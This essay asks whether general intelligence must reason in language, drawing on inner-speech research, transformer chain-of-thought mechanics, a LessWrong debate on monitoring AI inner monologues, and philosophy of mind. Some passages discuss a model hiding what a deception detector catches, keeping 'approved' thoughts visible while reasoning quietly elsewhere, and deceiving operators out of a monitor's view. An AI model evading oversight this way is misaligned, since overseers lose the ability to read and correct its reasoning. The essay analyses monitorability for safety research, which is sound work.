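# Does general intelligence need to reason in language?

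## The question and the background it needs

Many people talk to themselves silently, for example to rehearse a phone call or tell themselves off for missing a bus. Psychologists call silent talk in a natural language such as English *inner speech*, and a continuous stream of it an *inner monologue*. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on how researchers ask. The review *Inner Speech* describes an early study in which college students filled in a short questionnaire whenever a beeper went off, and roughly three quarters of the samples contained interior monologue. With a stricter method, in which people report only what they experienced in the second or two before the beep, the figure falls to 20–25%. It also varies among young adults, from none of a person's samples to 75% of them, according to *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*.

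Leading AI models do something that looks similar. Before they answer a hard question or take an action, they write out reasoning in words, sometimes thousands of them. This text is called a *chain of thought*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes training models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, put models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google in the same class.

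People and today's AI models are very different, but both are good at many things and do at least some of their reasoning in words. Any generally intelligent system may have to do this, or it may be one design among several, which today's models share with people because they learned from text that people wrote. A more specific version of this disagreement appears in arguments about future AI, where one side holds that any system able to speak must contain a running verbal summary of its own thinking, and the other holds that a system can produce speech on demand without one.

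### What counts as general intelligence

As a working definition, general intelligence here means competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system has never met. Researchers disagree about the details. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could work almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. A later book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin added the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system picks up skills on unknown tasks, and *Towards a Category-theoretic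 Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adopts his measure.

One weakness of defining AGI as matching people on most tasks is that performance is only as general as the set of tasks, and whoever claims to have built an AGI gets to choose the set. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection, but grants that if a system produced expert-grade output across most paid mental work, demanding more would look like metaphysics. People still disagree about what counts as AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company's Greg Brockman said he personally believed it had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

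Whether general intelligence needs language depends partly on how it is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten equally weighted parts, one of which is reading and writing, so a system with no written language cannot score above 90%, however capable it is otherwise. Their definition therefore requires a system to *use* language for a full score, but leaves open how it reasons internally. Burnell and colleagues' framework explicitly covers what a system accomplishes and not how it does so, and they allow that internal thoughts could take the form of language, images or something more abstract.

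### Four things "language-based" can mean

People call a mind language-based for at least four different reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A system may have learned from language without using it to communicate or reason. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) reports that artificial networks trained on images form visual representations much closer to people's when their training data also includes language. A network trained this way could be used only to sort photographs into numbered bins, with no words in its output or its internal processing.

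A system may use language to communicate with others. For example, a station announcement system that strings together recorded phrases addresses thousands of people a day, though it has learned nothing from text and has nothing to think about. In humans, *Inner Experiences*, an editorial introducing a collection of research, mentions patients with impaired inner speech who can still name objects aloud. Naming objects is much simpler than holding a conversation, so this shows at most that some outward speech can survive damage to inner speech.

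A model may reason in language internally, for example by deliberating in English for ten pages before outputting only a chess move or a command to a robot arm. Such a model would almost certainly have learned its English from text, so in practice reasoning in language is hard to separate from learning from it. Still, the learning isn't logically necessary, because a programmer with enough time could write the grammar and vocabulary in by hand.

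A system may also reason in an internal code that has sentence-like structure. A logic solver, for example, is a program that derives "q" from "p or q" and "not p" by rules that depend only on the shape of the formulas. Arkoudas and Batzoglou test AI models with a notation of this sort, a stripped-down language for writing machine-checkable proofs. The notation has a grammar and small parts that combine into larger ones, but nobody grows up speaking it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that human thought runs in an inner code with this kind of structure, a *language of thought*. If Fodor was right, all human thinking is language-based in a sense, but it does not follow that a mind needs English. The dispute about AI is over internal reasoning in a natural language.

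### Three senses of "necessary"

Something is *necessary in principle* for general intelligence if no general intelligence could lack it. Only an argument can establish such a claim about inner speech, because finding many minds that have it doesn't rule out one that lacks it. A single counterexample can refute the claim, such as a person or machine with general competence and no inner speech.

Something is *necessary in practice* if nobody can build a general intelligence with a tolerable amount of resources without it. One counterexample may not refute a claim of this kind. If somebody built a general intelligence that reasoned without words, but it took a thousand times the resources of one that used them, the claim would stand. Testing the claim requires comparing systems that reason with and without words on the same tasks, given the same resources. Such a claim can also stop being true,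 because the resources needed change with hardware and design.

Something is *necessary for development* if a mind needs it to acquire abilities but not to exercise them later. The natural test for language compares people who never had it with people who lost it as adults. Lupyan and colleagues cite both groups on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Deaf children who have had no contact with a conventional sign language struggle with it, while adults with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, show no pronounced deficit. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language may help people develop theory of mind but not be needed to use it afterwards. Not every ability follows this pattern, since they also cite impaired nonverbal reasoning in aphasia. For machines, the matching experiment would train comparable networks with and without language.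 Lupyan and colleagues predict, but have not shown, that networks without it would struggle with theory of mind and analogies.

None of these is the same as a habit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) separates the *necessity* to think out loud from the *propensity* to do so: on some tasks a model fails unless it writes its reasoning down, and on others it could manage without but writes anyway. Watching a model or a person reason in words does not show which is happening. To find out, somebody has to take the words away and see whether performance drops. Even a need found this way may be specific to one design. The necessity that Korbak and colleagues describe, for example, comes from how current language models work.

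### How a language model produces text

Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The software splits the input text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens' lists into later ones, and then a further calculation updates each list separately. The lists of numbers between input and output are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to calculate a probability for every token that might come next, and the software picks one.

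One run through the layers is a *forward pass*, and it yields one token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the layers again on the longer text, over and over until the answer is complete. In symbols, it draws the token z at position t from a distribution

p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}),

where everything after the bar is text that already exists, whether the user wrote it or the model did.

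When the model processes a new token, each layer can attend to the activations of earlier tokens only at that same layer. Information can therefore move from earlier tokens to later ones or from lower layers to higher ones, but not back down. Korbak and colleagues point out that a result formed in the upper layers can return to the lower ones only by being written as a token and fed back in as input. They therefore describe the chain of thought as a form of *working memory*, which stores intermediate results for further use.

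OpenAI has loosened the arrangement somewhat in GPT-6 Astra, which runs a block of layers several times before it outputs a token, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*. Astra still writes out a chain of reasoning, which OpenAI monitors, so Kahn's claim that a model of this type writes nothing in natural language except its final answer is too strong. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress the written chain.

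Developers train these models in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts upcoming text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine what every layer does, to reduce the error. Simple statistics are enough to learn that "morning" often follows "Good", but Lupyan and colleagues stress that a large enough model with enough text learns much more, including how to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

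The second stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts problems, writing a chain of thought and then an answer. A grader scores the answer, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the pure version of this method, nobody grades the chain of thought, so it changes only through its contribution to good answers. Korbak and colleagues observe that activations change in the same way. They attribute the chain of thought's readable English to the first stage, which leaves the model with a strong tendency to use words as people do. The reward does not depend on the text being in English, and they warn that with enough reinforcement learning the text might drift away from it.

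### One sum, worked both ways

If a model must answer 42 + 20 − 15 with only the result, and the result is a single token, it has one forward pass to compute 47.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied that pass in *All for One*. One of their models, Llama-3-8B, a small model with 32 layers, correctly answered 93% of sums of the form A + B − C. To find where the model does the calculation, they replaced each token's activations through roughly the lower half of the layers with an average taken over many other sums containing the same token. This kept each token from receiving information about the other numbers in the sum. They then let the last token receive information from the other tokens for just two layers before blocking it again. The altered model still correctly answered 94% of the sums that the intact model had got right.

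So the model can keep 42, 20 and 15 separate until its middle layers, then combine them at the final position and compute the answer there. Mamidanna and colleagues found no sign that it uses the method children learn at school, which would mean adding 42 and 20 at the position of the "20", storing the 62 there and subtracting 15 later. The method it does use is unreliable. The same model, Llama-3-8B, got only 30% of sums of the form A − B + C right, although its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 98%.

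When the model can write out its steps, it first produces "42 + 20 = 62", one token per pass. The 62 then becomes part of the input, and the lowest layers process it just as they process the original numbers, so only 62 − 15 remains. The full solution, "42 + 20 = 62. 62 − 15 = 47", is eleven tokens long, ignoring spaces, so it takes eleven passes instead of one. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "scratchpad effect" for this reuse of a written intermediate result. The 62 is useful because the next pass can use it as input. It is a numeral, and the mechanism doesn't require it to be an English word.

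The extra passes help very little with a sum this small, but they matter more for harder arithmetic. In the tests in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models did excellently on addition whether or not they reasoned at length first. On multiplication and division, no model without written reasoning got above 60% on the accuracy score. Results improved only when models had a large allowance of reasoning tokens, and they then used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and long multiplication needs many steps one after another.

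## The argument from speech to an inner monologue, and the reply

Written steps help a language model because of how its layers pass information along, so a system built some other way might not need them. A more general argument for an inner monologue starts from the ability to speak. Jacob Cannell and John Wentworth debated it in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Cannell, who runs a marketplace for computing power, thought that any AGI able to use human language would probably have an inner monologue. Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), thought this didn't follow.

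### Why anyone wanted a readable monologue

The exchange took place in the comments on *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* (2022), a research plan by a small team that Wentworth was mentoring. The team wanted to find out how training gives an AI system its values, then use that knowledge to give a powerful language model a value such as niceness. That model would then help researchers with the rest of the alignment problem. The team began by training a language model called GPT-J to play text adventure games. An older model, GPT-2, was too weak for this, partly because it tended to make up invalid actions, such as writing that it had taken the gold out of a locked box.

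The plan required a way to check which values a model had ended up with. Nobody can read a model's goals from its activations, so the team wanted to train the model to write a monologue about its decisions and to ensure that the decisions depended on the monologue. If they didn't, the model could decide first and write something agreeable afterwards.

Cannell had a similar motive. He wrote in a later comment that he had long thought being able to monitor AI agents' inner monologues would be important for security and control. He was praising a new method for detecting deception, though he wondered whether training models against the detector would make them more honest or only better at hiding what it detects.

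Wentworth doubted that monologues could do this job. He borrowed a point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that words only trace real thoughts. He was sure that a model's internal values weren't in English, so he expected the training to produce text loosely related to some values, "maybe". Another commenter thought this went too far, because a running account in words could help people predict what an AI was about to do even if the AI didn't think in words. The commenter granted that intelligent agents don't inherently have an inner monologue. Wentworth replied that being somewhat useful wasn't enough, because many things are slightly useful but never add up to a solution.

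### The argument, step by step

Cannell's claim was bolder, because on his view nobody would have to add the monologue. It would come with the ability to use language. His argument has five steps:

1. An AGI must be able to use human language.
2. Using language means compressing internal states and computations into a stream of text.
3. So some part of an AGI does this compressing.
4. So an AGI will probably have an inner monologue.
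5. People can read the monologue by connecting it to tools for search and monitoring.

Not every definition of AGI includes the first step, but it is easy to grant because anyone who builds an AGI will want to give it instructions and ask it questions. The step has to include producing language as well as understanding it. A robot that follows spoken orders only has to turn words into internal states, while the rest of the argument is about turning internal states into words.

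The second step is true of some speech. Someone explaining why she is leaving her job compresses months of thought into a few sentences. But someone reading a bedtime story aloud may be thinking about dinner, and a listener couldn't tell that from the words. Even when words result from a calculation, they may not describe it. Llama-3-8B's answer of "47", for instance, doesn't show how the model did the sum.

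If the second step holds for at least some of what an AGI says, the third step follows, and something in the system can turn internal states into words. The problem is the move from the third step to the fourth, which Wentworth called "wayyyyy too big a jump" for two reasons. A system could speak without summarizing most of its internal activity, and it could produce words only when needed instead of continuously.

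Some notation makes both gaps easier to see. Let s_t be the system's complete internal state at time t, and let D be a procedure that turns a state into words. To be able to speak about itself, a system needs to have D and to run it when someone asks. To have an inner monologue, it needs to compute

w_t = D(s_t)

at nearly every moment, whether or not anyone has asked. A state is *summarizable* if D could put it into words, and *summarized* if D is in fact doing so. D may also use only a small part of s_t and ignore the rest. A full *verbal summary layer* would need a D that runs all the time and covers most of what the system is doing. The ability to speak guarantees neither.

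The fifth step needs its own argument. A person's inner speech may be in plain English, but nobody else can hear it. Engineers have better access to an artificial system, since they can record every number in it, but they would still have to know which numbers encode the monologue and how. That problem disappears if the system writes its monologue out as ordinary text, but engineers would have to choose that design, because the ability to speak doesn't require it.

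### A planner that speaks only when asked

Suppose a warehouse has a planning system that stores the positions of 40,000 pallets, the battery level of every forklift and the departure time of every truck, all as numbers. Once a second it calculates the cost of thousands of possible schedules and sends the cheapest to the forklifts. The planner also has a speech module, which stays off until somebody asks a question.

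At 14:05 a supervisor asks why truck 7 hasn't left. The speech module switches on, looks up the truck in the current schedule, and answers, "Truck 7 is waiting for two pallets. The forklift that will bring them is charging until 14:20." Then it switches off.

The planner isn't an AGI, but it uses language, as the first step requires. When it answers the supervisor, it compresses a large internal state into two sentences, as in the second step, and its speech module does the compressing, as in the third. It still has no inner monologue. At 14:04 and 14:06 it was producing no words, and the forklifts kept moving. Its state could have been summarized at any time, at least about truck 7, but the planner only did so while it was answering.

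Someone could object that the planner is narrow, and that a *general* intelligence would have to think its problems through in words. That may be true, but then an AGI would need an inner monologue to reason, even if it never spoke to anyone, and the argument from speech would add nothing.

The planner also shows that an internal state may be only partly summarizable. If the supervisor asks why the planner chose this schedule over the next best one, the reason may be that 3,000 small differences in cost added up in its favor. The speech module can correctly say that the schedule was cheaper overall, but that tells the supervisor very little. It could also list all 3,000 differences, but nobody would read them.

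A technician at the warehouse could easily set the speech module to report every second on what the planner is doing and why, and save the reports. But the planner would never read them, so if a bug made them wrong, they could stay wrong for months without delaying a truck. This is why *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* calls for decisions to depend on the monologue. If a system has to use its own words to reach a decision, errors in the words are likely to show up in the decision, though the words may still leave a lot out.

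### From "essential" to "low cost"

Cannell partly conceded the point. He replied that most brains work in a "summarizable rather than summarized" way, and that this is a valid path to AGI. But he thought people should ask whether having an inner monologue makes a mind perform much worse, rather than whether it is essential. His rough guess was that turning off the brain's language production centers would save about 10% of the brain's resources.

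He gave no measurement to support the 10%, and it covers only the extra resources that speech uses, not the delay it causes. Wentworth was more concerned about delay. He said that he can easily turn off his inner monologue and sometimes does, and that his thoughts then run ahead because they no longer have to wait for the words. Speech can use extra resources without causing delay. Suppose the warehouse's speech module takes three seconds to produce a report. If it runs on its own computer and describes only every third plan, it doesn't slow the planner down. If the planner has to wait for each report before it makes the next plan, it makes a third as many plans.

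The two also disagreed about what human thought is like. Wentworth said the best case for an AGI with a monologue would start from the fact that people have one, which is some evidence that other minds would too. But he argued that even in people, the monologue captures only a small part of what the mind does. People mostly don't put their mental images, urges, flinches and instinctive judgments of good and bad into words. They can also turn the monologue off and carry on with their day.

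Cannell asked for evidence of that last point. The only example he could think of was meditation, and people don't do important intellectual work while meditating. Wentworth cited his own experience and said he recalled that people absorbed in a task usually have no monologue. A third commenter said their monologue switches on and off several times a day. They found simple tasks easier without it, and explicit reasoning and storytelling easier with it.

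None of this is strong evidence, because people are poor judges of their own inner speech. Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue* quotes the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who says that nearly everybody believes they have inner speech all the time and that people are ignorant about their own inner experience. In the beeper studies, people report on single moments instead. The results support Wentworth's claim that the monologue isn't continuous, but they don't show whether people think faster or better without it.

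Wentworth then questioned whether most thoughts can be summarized, since people have great difficulty putting many of them into words. Cannell replied that he might be unusual in this respect, and that an inner monologue can be partly nonverbal. His own often contains abstract pictures. If pictures count, a monologue is easier to find in people, but Cannell's original argument gets weaker, because the ability to speak is poor evidence for a stream of inner pictures and a monitor that reads text would miss them.

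Cannell then argued that even if 99% of people had no inner monologue, a few highly capable people who do have one would be enough to show that it doesn't reduce efficiency. An AGI's builders could therefore include a monologue as a safety feature with little loss of efficiency. Wentworth answered, "That argument I buy."

The argument is good, but Cannell's conclusion is a little too strong. Able people with inner monologues show that having one is compatible with high ability. They don't show that it doesn't hinder them, because the same people might do better without it. To measure any hindrance, someone would have to compare the same people with and without an inner monologue.

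The argument establishes less about machines. It gives reason to expect that *some* design with a monologue could reach human-level ability, since brains are such a design. It doesn't show how many extra resources a monologue would require in a different design, such as the warehouse planner. Even a small addition could matter if a competitor's system works without a monologue and gets its answers sooner. The argument also gives builders no reason to expect a monologue to appear by itself. Cannell began by predicting what an AGI would be like and ended up recommending a feature, and Wentworth accepted only the argument that the feature would require few extra resources.

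Cannell closed with a passage from Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child. Keller described the time before her teacher arrived as a "no-world" in which she had neither will nor intellect. At most, this suggests that a mind needs language to develop, not that an adult mind has to keep talking to itself. Keller was also recalling the period years later, after language had changed how she thought.

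### The top of a hierarchy

Cannell defended the monologue in a second LessWrong discussion, under the post *How could we know that an AGI system will have good consequences?* In the post's scenario, readers are about to launch an AGI and are at least 50% confident that it will use its power to safely end the most dangerous period of AI development. They must then explain why they believe this. One kind of explanation is that people have reviewed the AGI's plan in advance and trust it. Cannell answered that an AGI modeled on the brain would naturally have an inner monologue that people could monitor.

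This time he was talking about AGI modeled on the brain, so the argument no longer rested on speech alone. He pictured the brain as a hierarchy that compresses information from the senses in stages, each more abstract than the last, because the senses deliver far more than the brain can use. The primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, is near the bottom. Monitoring it would be almost useless because each bit of its activity reveals so little about what the person is doing. The inner monologue is at the top, where each bit is the most informative. If the monologue left out something important, people could also look at lower levels, and in the earlier thread Cannell had suggested training extra AI models to examine any moment of thought in more detail.

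The warehouse example shows why this is appealing. A supervisor learns more from "I'm clearing dock 3 for the three o'clock truck" than from a page of pallet coordinates. But even the summary with the most information per bit can leave out the fact the reader needs. The compression keeps what is useful to the system, which may not be what people want when they check an AI's intentions. If an AI were planning to deceive its operators, they would need to know whether the plan would appear at the top of the hierarchy, and they can't infer that just from knowing that the top is highly compressed.

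Other commenters doubted that the monologue is where the important thinking happens. One said that most of their own thinking is fast, automatic and nonverbal, and never appears in their monologue. Another suggested deliberately making an AGI think as verbally as possible, which they thought was worth trying but not sufficient. Someone replied that this is a much weaker claim than Cannell's, because engineers would have to do something special to get the monologue. They added that nearly all the hard parts of thinking are nonverbal, even in the most verbal people.

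Cannell answered that disabling the parts of the brain responsible for inner monologue would seriously impair thinking as well as speech, and leave a person largely unable to carry out complex long-term plans. Researchers can check this prediction in people who have lost language through brain damage, unlike the reports about what thinking feels like. He also expected commercial pressure to push AI towards verbal thinking. Nearly all large image models already translated between images and text, and he thought robots would eventually translate between text and their internal models of the world.

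A further objection was that people can control their own monologues. One commenter described making thoughts about "officially approved" actions loud, while running other thoughts quietly in the background and stopping them whenever they surfaced in words. They admitted they were bad at it and left plenty of traces, but thought they could get much better in a weekend if they had a reason to. A monitored AI might have a reason. This is one person's report about their own mind, so it is weak evidence of how well the trick works. Still, if a system can control its monologue even partly, people can't assume that the monologue is a complete record.

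An honest monologue can also be hard to understand. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AGI might be built to work like the brain, discusses Cannell's proposal in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. He supports "listening in" on an AGI's monologue, especially if people can make the AGI as verbal as possible, but he doesn't want to expect too much from it. His own inner speech is full of made-up terms that only he understands, and he uses the same words for very different thoughts, so someone with a perfect transcript could still misunderstand him.

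### Words as triggers

Another, more far-reaching argument on LessWrong is that a mind *cannot* do most of its thinking in natural language while using that language the way people do. On this view, when people use words, the words mainly trigger nonverbal thinking, where most of the real reasoning happens. A person can say "you know that thing where…", add a couple of examples and be understood at once by a friend who has the same ideas in mind. A stranger may get nothing from the same words, because most of the content was in what the two friends already knew.

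The example shows that words often express much less than the thought behind them, but not that they must. People who write a legal contract or a long proof try to put as much as possible into words so that strangers can follow. Even then, the reader has to understand each line and see why it follows from the last, and little of that work is on the page. The argument is more convincing as a claim that much of thinking isn't put into words than as a proof that verbal thought is impossible.

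It also fits language models well. When a model writes out a sum, the chain of thought records the intermediate results, but the calculation happens between one token and the next, so a person reading the tokens can check the results but not the steps between them. The commenter who made the argument accepted that a system could have many parts that pass natural language to one another, and counted nearly all the language models of the time as examples.

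How much this matters for safety depends on how much a model can do between tokens. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* had already considered this. In reply to Wentworth, the team agreed that a lot of hidden computation would remain, and said they hoped to get as much as possible into words. They proposed limiting the *serial depth* of a forward pass, the number of steps that must be computed one after another, so that the model had less room to work out a deception before writing anything down. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-6 Astra, whose repeated layers increase serial depth.

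Such a limit could make a monologue a greater handicap than Cannell's argument suggests, especially for a system that is better than people at its task. Another LessWrong commenter argued that developers can have any two, but not all three, of the things they want from a written chain of thought: superhuman performance, an accurate record of how the system reached its answer, and text that people can understand. The commenter's example was the chess endgame table, a database that lists the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Its moves are perfect, but there are far too many positions for any short explanation to cover.

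An endgame table is an extreme case, because it only stores answers that a computer worked out beforehand. A system that plans and weighs alternatives may at least sometimes have reasons that fit into a few sentences. Another participant in that discussion was willing to give up superhuman performance for a while, since a human-level system with an accurate and readable chain of thought could already do a great deal of safety research. Human level is also where Cannell's evidence applies, because it comes from people.

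## Philosophical positions on whether thought needs language

The warehouse planner plans in numbers and translates its plans into words only if someone asks. Cannell and Wentworth agreed that a mind could work this way but disagreed about how much of its activity it would put into words. Some philosophers deny that anything can think without first having a language. Others give language a smaller role, either as a link between separate kinds of thinking or as a tool that people learn from one another. Jerry Fodor held that thought has its own language, distinct from any that people speak.

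### Belief and the interpretation of others

In his 1982 essay "Rational Animals", the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without a language has no beliefs, and therefore no desires, hopes or intentions. He discussed the philosopher Norman Malcolm's story about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog stands barking at the oak. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up that oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. These are different beliefs for a person, who can hold one without the other, but it is hard to see what could settle whether the dog holds the second.

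Davidson admitted that such cases show only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language. His main argument starts from surprise. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised about the coin, he has to notice that his earlier belief was false, whereas a loud noise could startle him whatever he believed. Noticing that a belief was false is itself a belief about a belief, so he needs the concept of belief. Davidson held that anyone with a stock of beliefs must be open to such surprises, and so must have the concept.

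Davidson then argued that the concept of belief depends on language. To have the concept is to understand that a belief can be wrong, because the world doesn't change to fit what anyone thinks. People who talk to each other clearly understand this, since they can disagree about a coin only if they have the same coin in mind. Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to show that language is the only way to reach this understanding, and offered an analogy instead of a proof. An observer who can't move can tell an object's direction but not its distance, and needs a second viewpoint to locate it. Davidson suggested that a creature gets the idea of an objective world in a similar way, when language connects two viewpoints on the same object.

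Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes Davidson's whole argument work. The phrase might mean understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Most developmental psychologists think children can't do this until about the age of four, yet much younger children tell people what they want and where they think the ball is. Some newer experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, but if so, the concept doesn't depend on language. The phrase might instead mean only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Infants seem to have this understanding too. In one experiment, five-month-olds watched two toys go behind a screen, one after the other, and looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one toy than when it revealed two.

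A defender of Davidson could reply that longer looking shows only that an expectation failed, not that the infant thinks it was *wrong*. That may be true, but if an infant can expect two toys without thinking about its own beliefs, it is hard to see why a simple belief should require the concept of belief. Roskies adds that the analogy with two viewpoints doesn't require words, because two creatures could also compare viewpoints by doing something together with the same object.

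If Davidson is right, thought requires language in principle, but it doesn't require inner speech. He explicitly rejected the idea that each thought needs a sentence to express it. On his view, a thinker must be able to express many thoughts and interpret other speakers, so it must be able to summarize many of its states, but it can go for hours without doing so.

Davidson's conclusion is also about belief, not ability. He allowed that a creature without language can tell colors and shapes apart, learn, and respond to new situations as it did to similar old ones. Couto disputes the common reading of Davidson as a follower of Descartes, for whom animals were mindless machines. Davidson instead compared such creatures to a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knows nothing about missiles may predict its path well by supposing that it wants to destroy an airplane, though it wants nothing. The same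 could be true of a machine without language that outperformed people at every task except communication. Davidson would deny that the machine had beliefs, but his argument gives no reason to think it would be impossible to build.

### Sentences that join specialized systems

Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, sets Davidson's argument aside because he thinks it depends on assuming that a thought can't exist unless an observer could have grounds for attributing it. Carruthers takes thoughts to be real states inside the thinker. He argues that human minds happen to build some thoughts partly from natural-language sentences, and that these sentences connect systems that otherwise work separately.

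Carruthers assumes that the mind contains specialized systems for subjects such as the shape of a space, the behavior of objects and the minds of other people. Because people can talk about all these subjects, the language system must be connected to all of these systems, so it is well placed to combine their outputs. Suppose somebody hides a toy in a rectangular room where one of the short walls is blue. One system produces the thought that the toy is where a long left-hand wall meets a short right-hand wall, which fits two diagonally opposite corners. Another produces the thought that the toy is by the blue wall, which also fits two corners. The language system turns each thought into a sentence. Because English allows another adjective before "wall", it can merge the two sentences into "the toy is where a long left-hand wall meets a short blue right-hand wall", which fits only one corner.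 If the person then says the sentence silently, they also hear it in their imagination, and the combined thought goes back to the specialized systems, which can work on it further.

Carruthers thinks people can also build such a sentence from words and grammar without any sound, and that the thought is then unconscious. Someone could therefore reason in sentences without noticing an inner monologue.

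His main evidence comes from experiments with rooms like this one. When researchers showed rats where food was in a rectangular box and then disoriented them, the rats searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite equally often, even when a colored wall or a strong smell marked the correct corner. Young children made the same mistake with a hidden object, and only their use of phrases such as "left of the red one" predicted whether they would succeed. Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues then had adults do the task while repeating recorded speech as they heard it, which kept their language systems busy. These adults were much worse than usual at combining the two clues, while adults who copied a rhythm with their hands were only a little worse.

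Later experiments weakened this evidence. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?*, found the effect only when participants got no explicit instructions. A spatial task interfered at least as much as repeating speech did, and neither task interfered in a larger room. In *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, repeating speech interfered only when the instructions were unclear and the room had visual distractions. Repeating nonsense syllables had much the same effect as repeating meaningful prose, which suggests that any interference didn't come from understanding sentences.

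Carruthers had already replied to some objections. Young children do better in larger rooms, and he suggested that walking to a corner gives them the time and motive to put the clues together in words. That can't explain why adults succeed in a larger room while repeating speech, which keeps their language systems busy throughout. Monkeys and chickens can also solve the task, and he suggested that they use the clues one after the other. They could find the colored wall first and then choose the correct end of it by its shape, without joining the clues in a single thought. This is plausible, but people could do the same, so the task is a poor test of whether anyone joins the clues.

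He has better evidence for a narrower claim about numbers. When bilingual students learned arithmetic in Russian or English, they retrieved exact numbers more effectively in the language they had learned them in, but approximate numbers equally well in both. People may therefore store exact numbers in words, even if they don't need words to connect a wall's color with its length.

Even if Carruthers is entirely right, sentences are necessary only for some human thinking. He says that joining specialized systems doesn't logically require grammar, and that other kinds of mind might do it without natural language. The need he describes depends on the mind's design, just as a transformer's need to write down intermediate results depends on its design.

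### A social tool turned inward

Young children often talk aloud to themselves. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought they did this because they didn't yet understand conversation, and that it didn't develop into anything. His contemporary Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, describes a child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying her shoes. The rhyme reminds her what to do next and keeps her attention on the knot, as an adult's instructions would. Vygotsky held that this talk is conversation the child has learned to hold alone, and that it gradually shrinks to muttering and whispering before becoming silent inner speech.

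Carruthers distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this idea. In the weak version, language is necessary for development because children need speech to acquire certain skills. In the strong version, speech remains part of the system adults use to control their own behavior. A child who needs a rhyme to learn to tie her shoes fits both versions, because she may later tie them while talking about something else.

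The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further than Vygotsky. He thought that before language, the brain was a collection of parallel processors with limited powers, and that learning a language in effect installed a new machine on top of them. This machine handles one sentence after another, following patterns of reasoning from the surrounding culture. Dennett called it the *Joycean machine*, after James Joyce's stream-of-consciousness writing.

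Carruthers objects that Dennett underrates minds without language. A low-ranking male chimpanzee may spend months building an alliance with the second-ranking male until they can overthrow the leader. Apes also keep track of who has groomed whom and who has fallen out with whom. They could hardly do this unless they represented individuals and relationships separately and could recombine them. Dennett grants that animals think, but by thinking he means only behaving in ways that others can interpret as thought, so apes could think in his sense without having structured thoughts. This view is consistent, but he still needs another explanation of how apes keep up with so many changing relationships.

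Carruthers keeps part of Dennett's idea. He accepts that people can ask themselves questions in words, that this can activate several specialized systems, and that the answers can raise new questions. He also finds it plausible that people can do exact long division only by consciously imagining numerals.

The philosopher Andy Clark's 1998 essay *Magic words* compares words with tools such as compasses, maps and slide rules. Someone who writes an idea down doesn't have to remember it and can criticize it later, and inner speech may offer some of the same help. According to Buckner, Clark also compares words with mangrove seeds, which take root in shallow water so that land builds up around them. A child may learn the word "justice" long before she knows much about justice, and the word gives her something to attach later examples to.

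If language is a tool for thinking, most thinking must happen outside it, because using a tool already takes some thought. Clark can accept that, but it is harder to say why the tool has to be a natural language. He raised this problem in *Linguistic anchors in the sea of thought*, a response to the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who had suggested that language lets people pay attention to abstract concepts and steps of reasoning they couldn't otherwise examine. Clark asked why a private inner code couldn't do the same. He answered that the demands of communication have made public language expressive enough for the job, though something else could have done it. On this view, people may need language in practice because they had no better tool, but engineers could design another.

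### Fodor's language of thought

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that thinking consists of building and transforming inner symbols, which combine by rules as words do. He thought that everyone already has this private code. Bownds (2006), in *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche*, calls this the "pure translation" view, on which knowing English is knowing how to match its expressions with expressions in the code.

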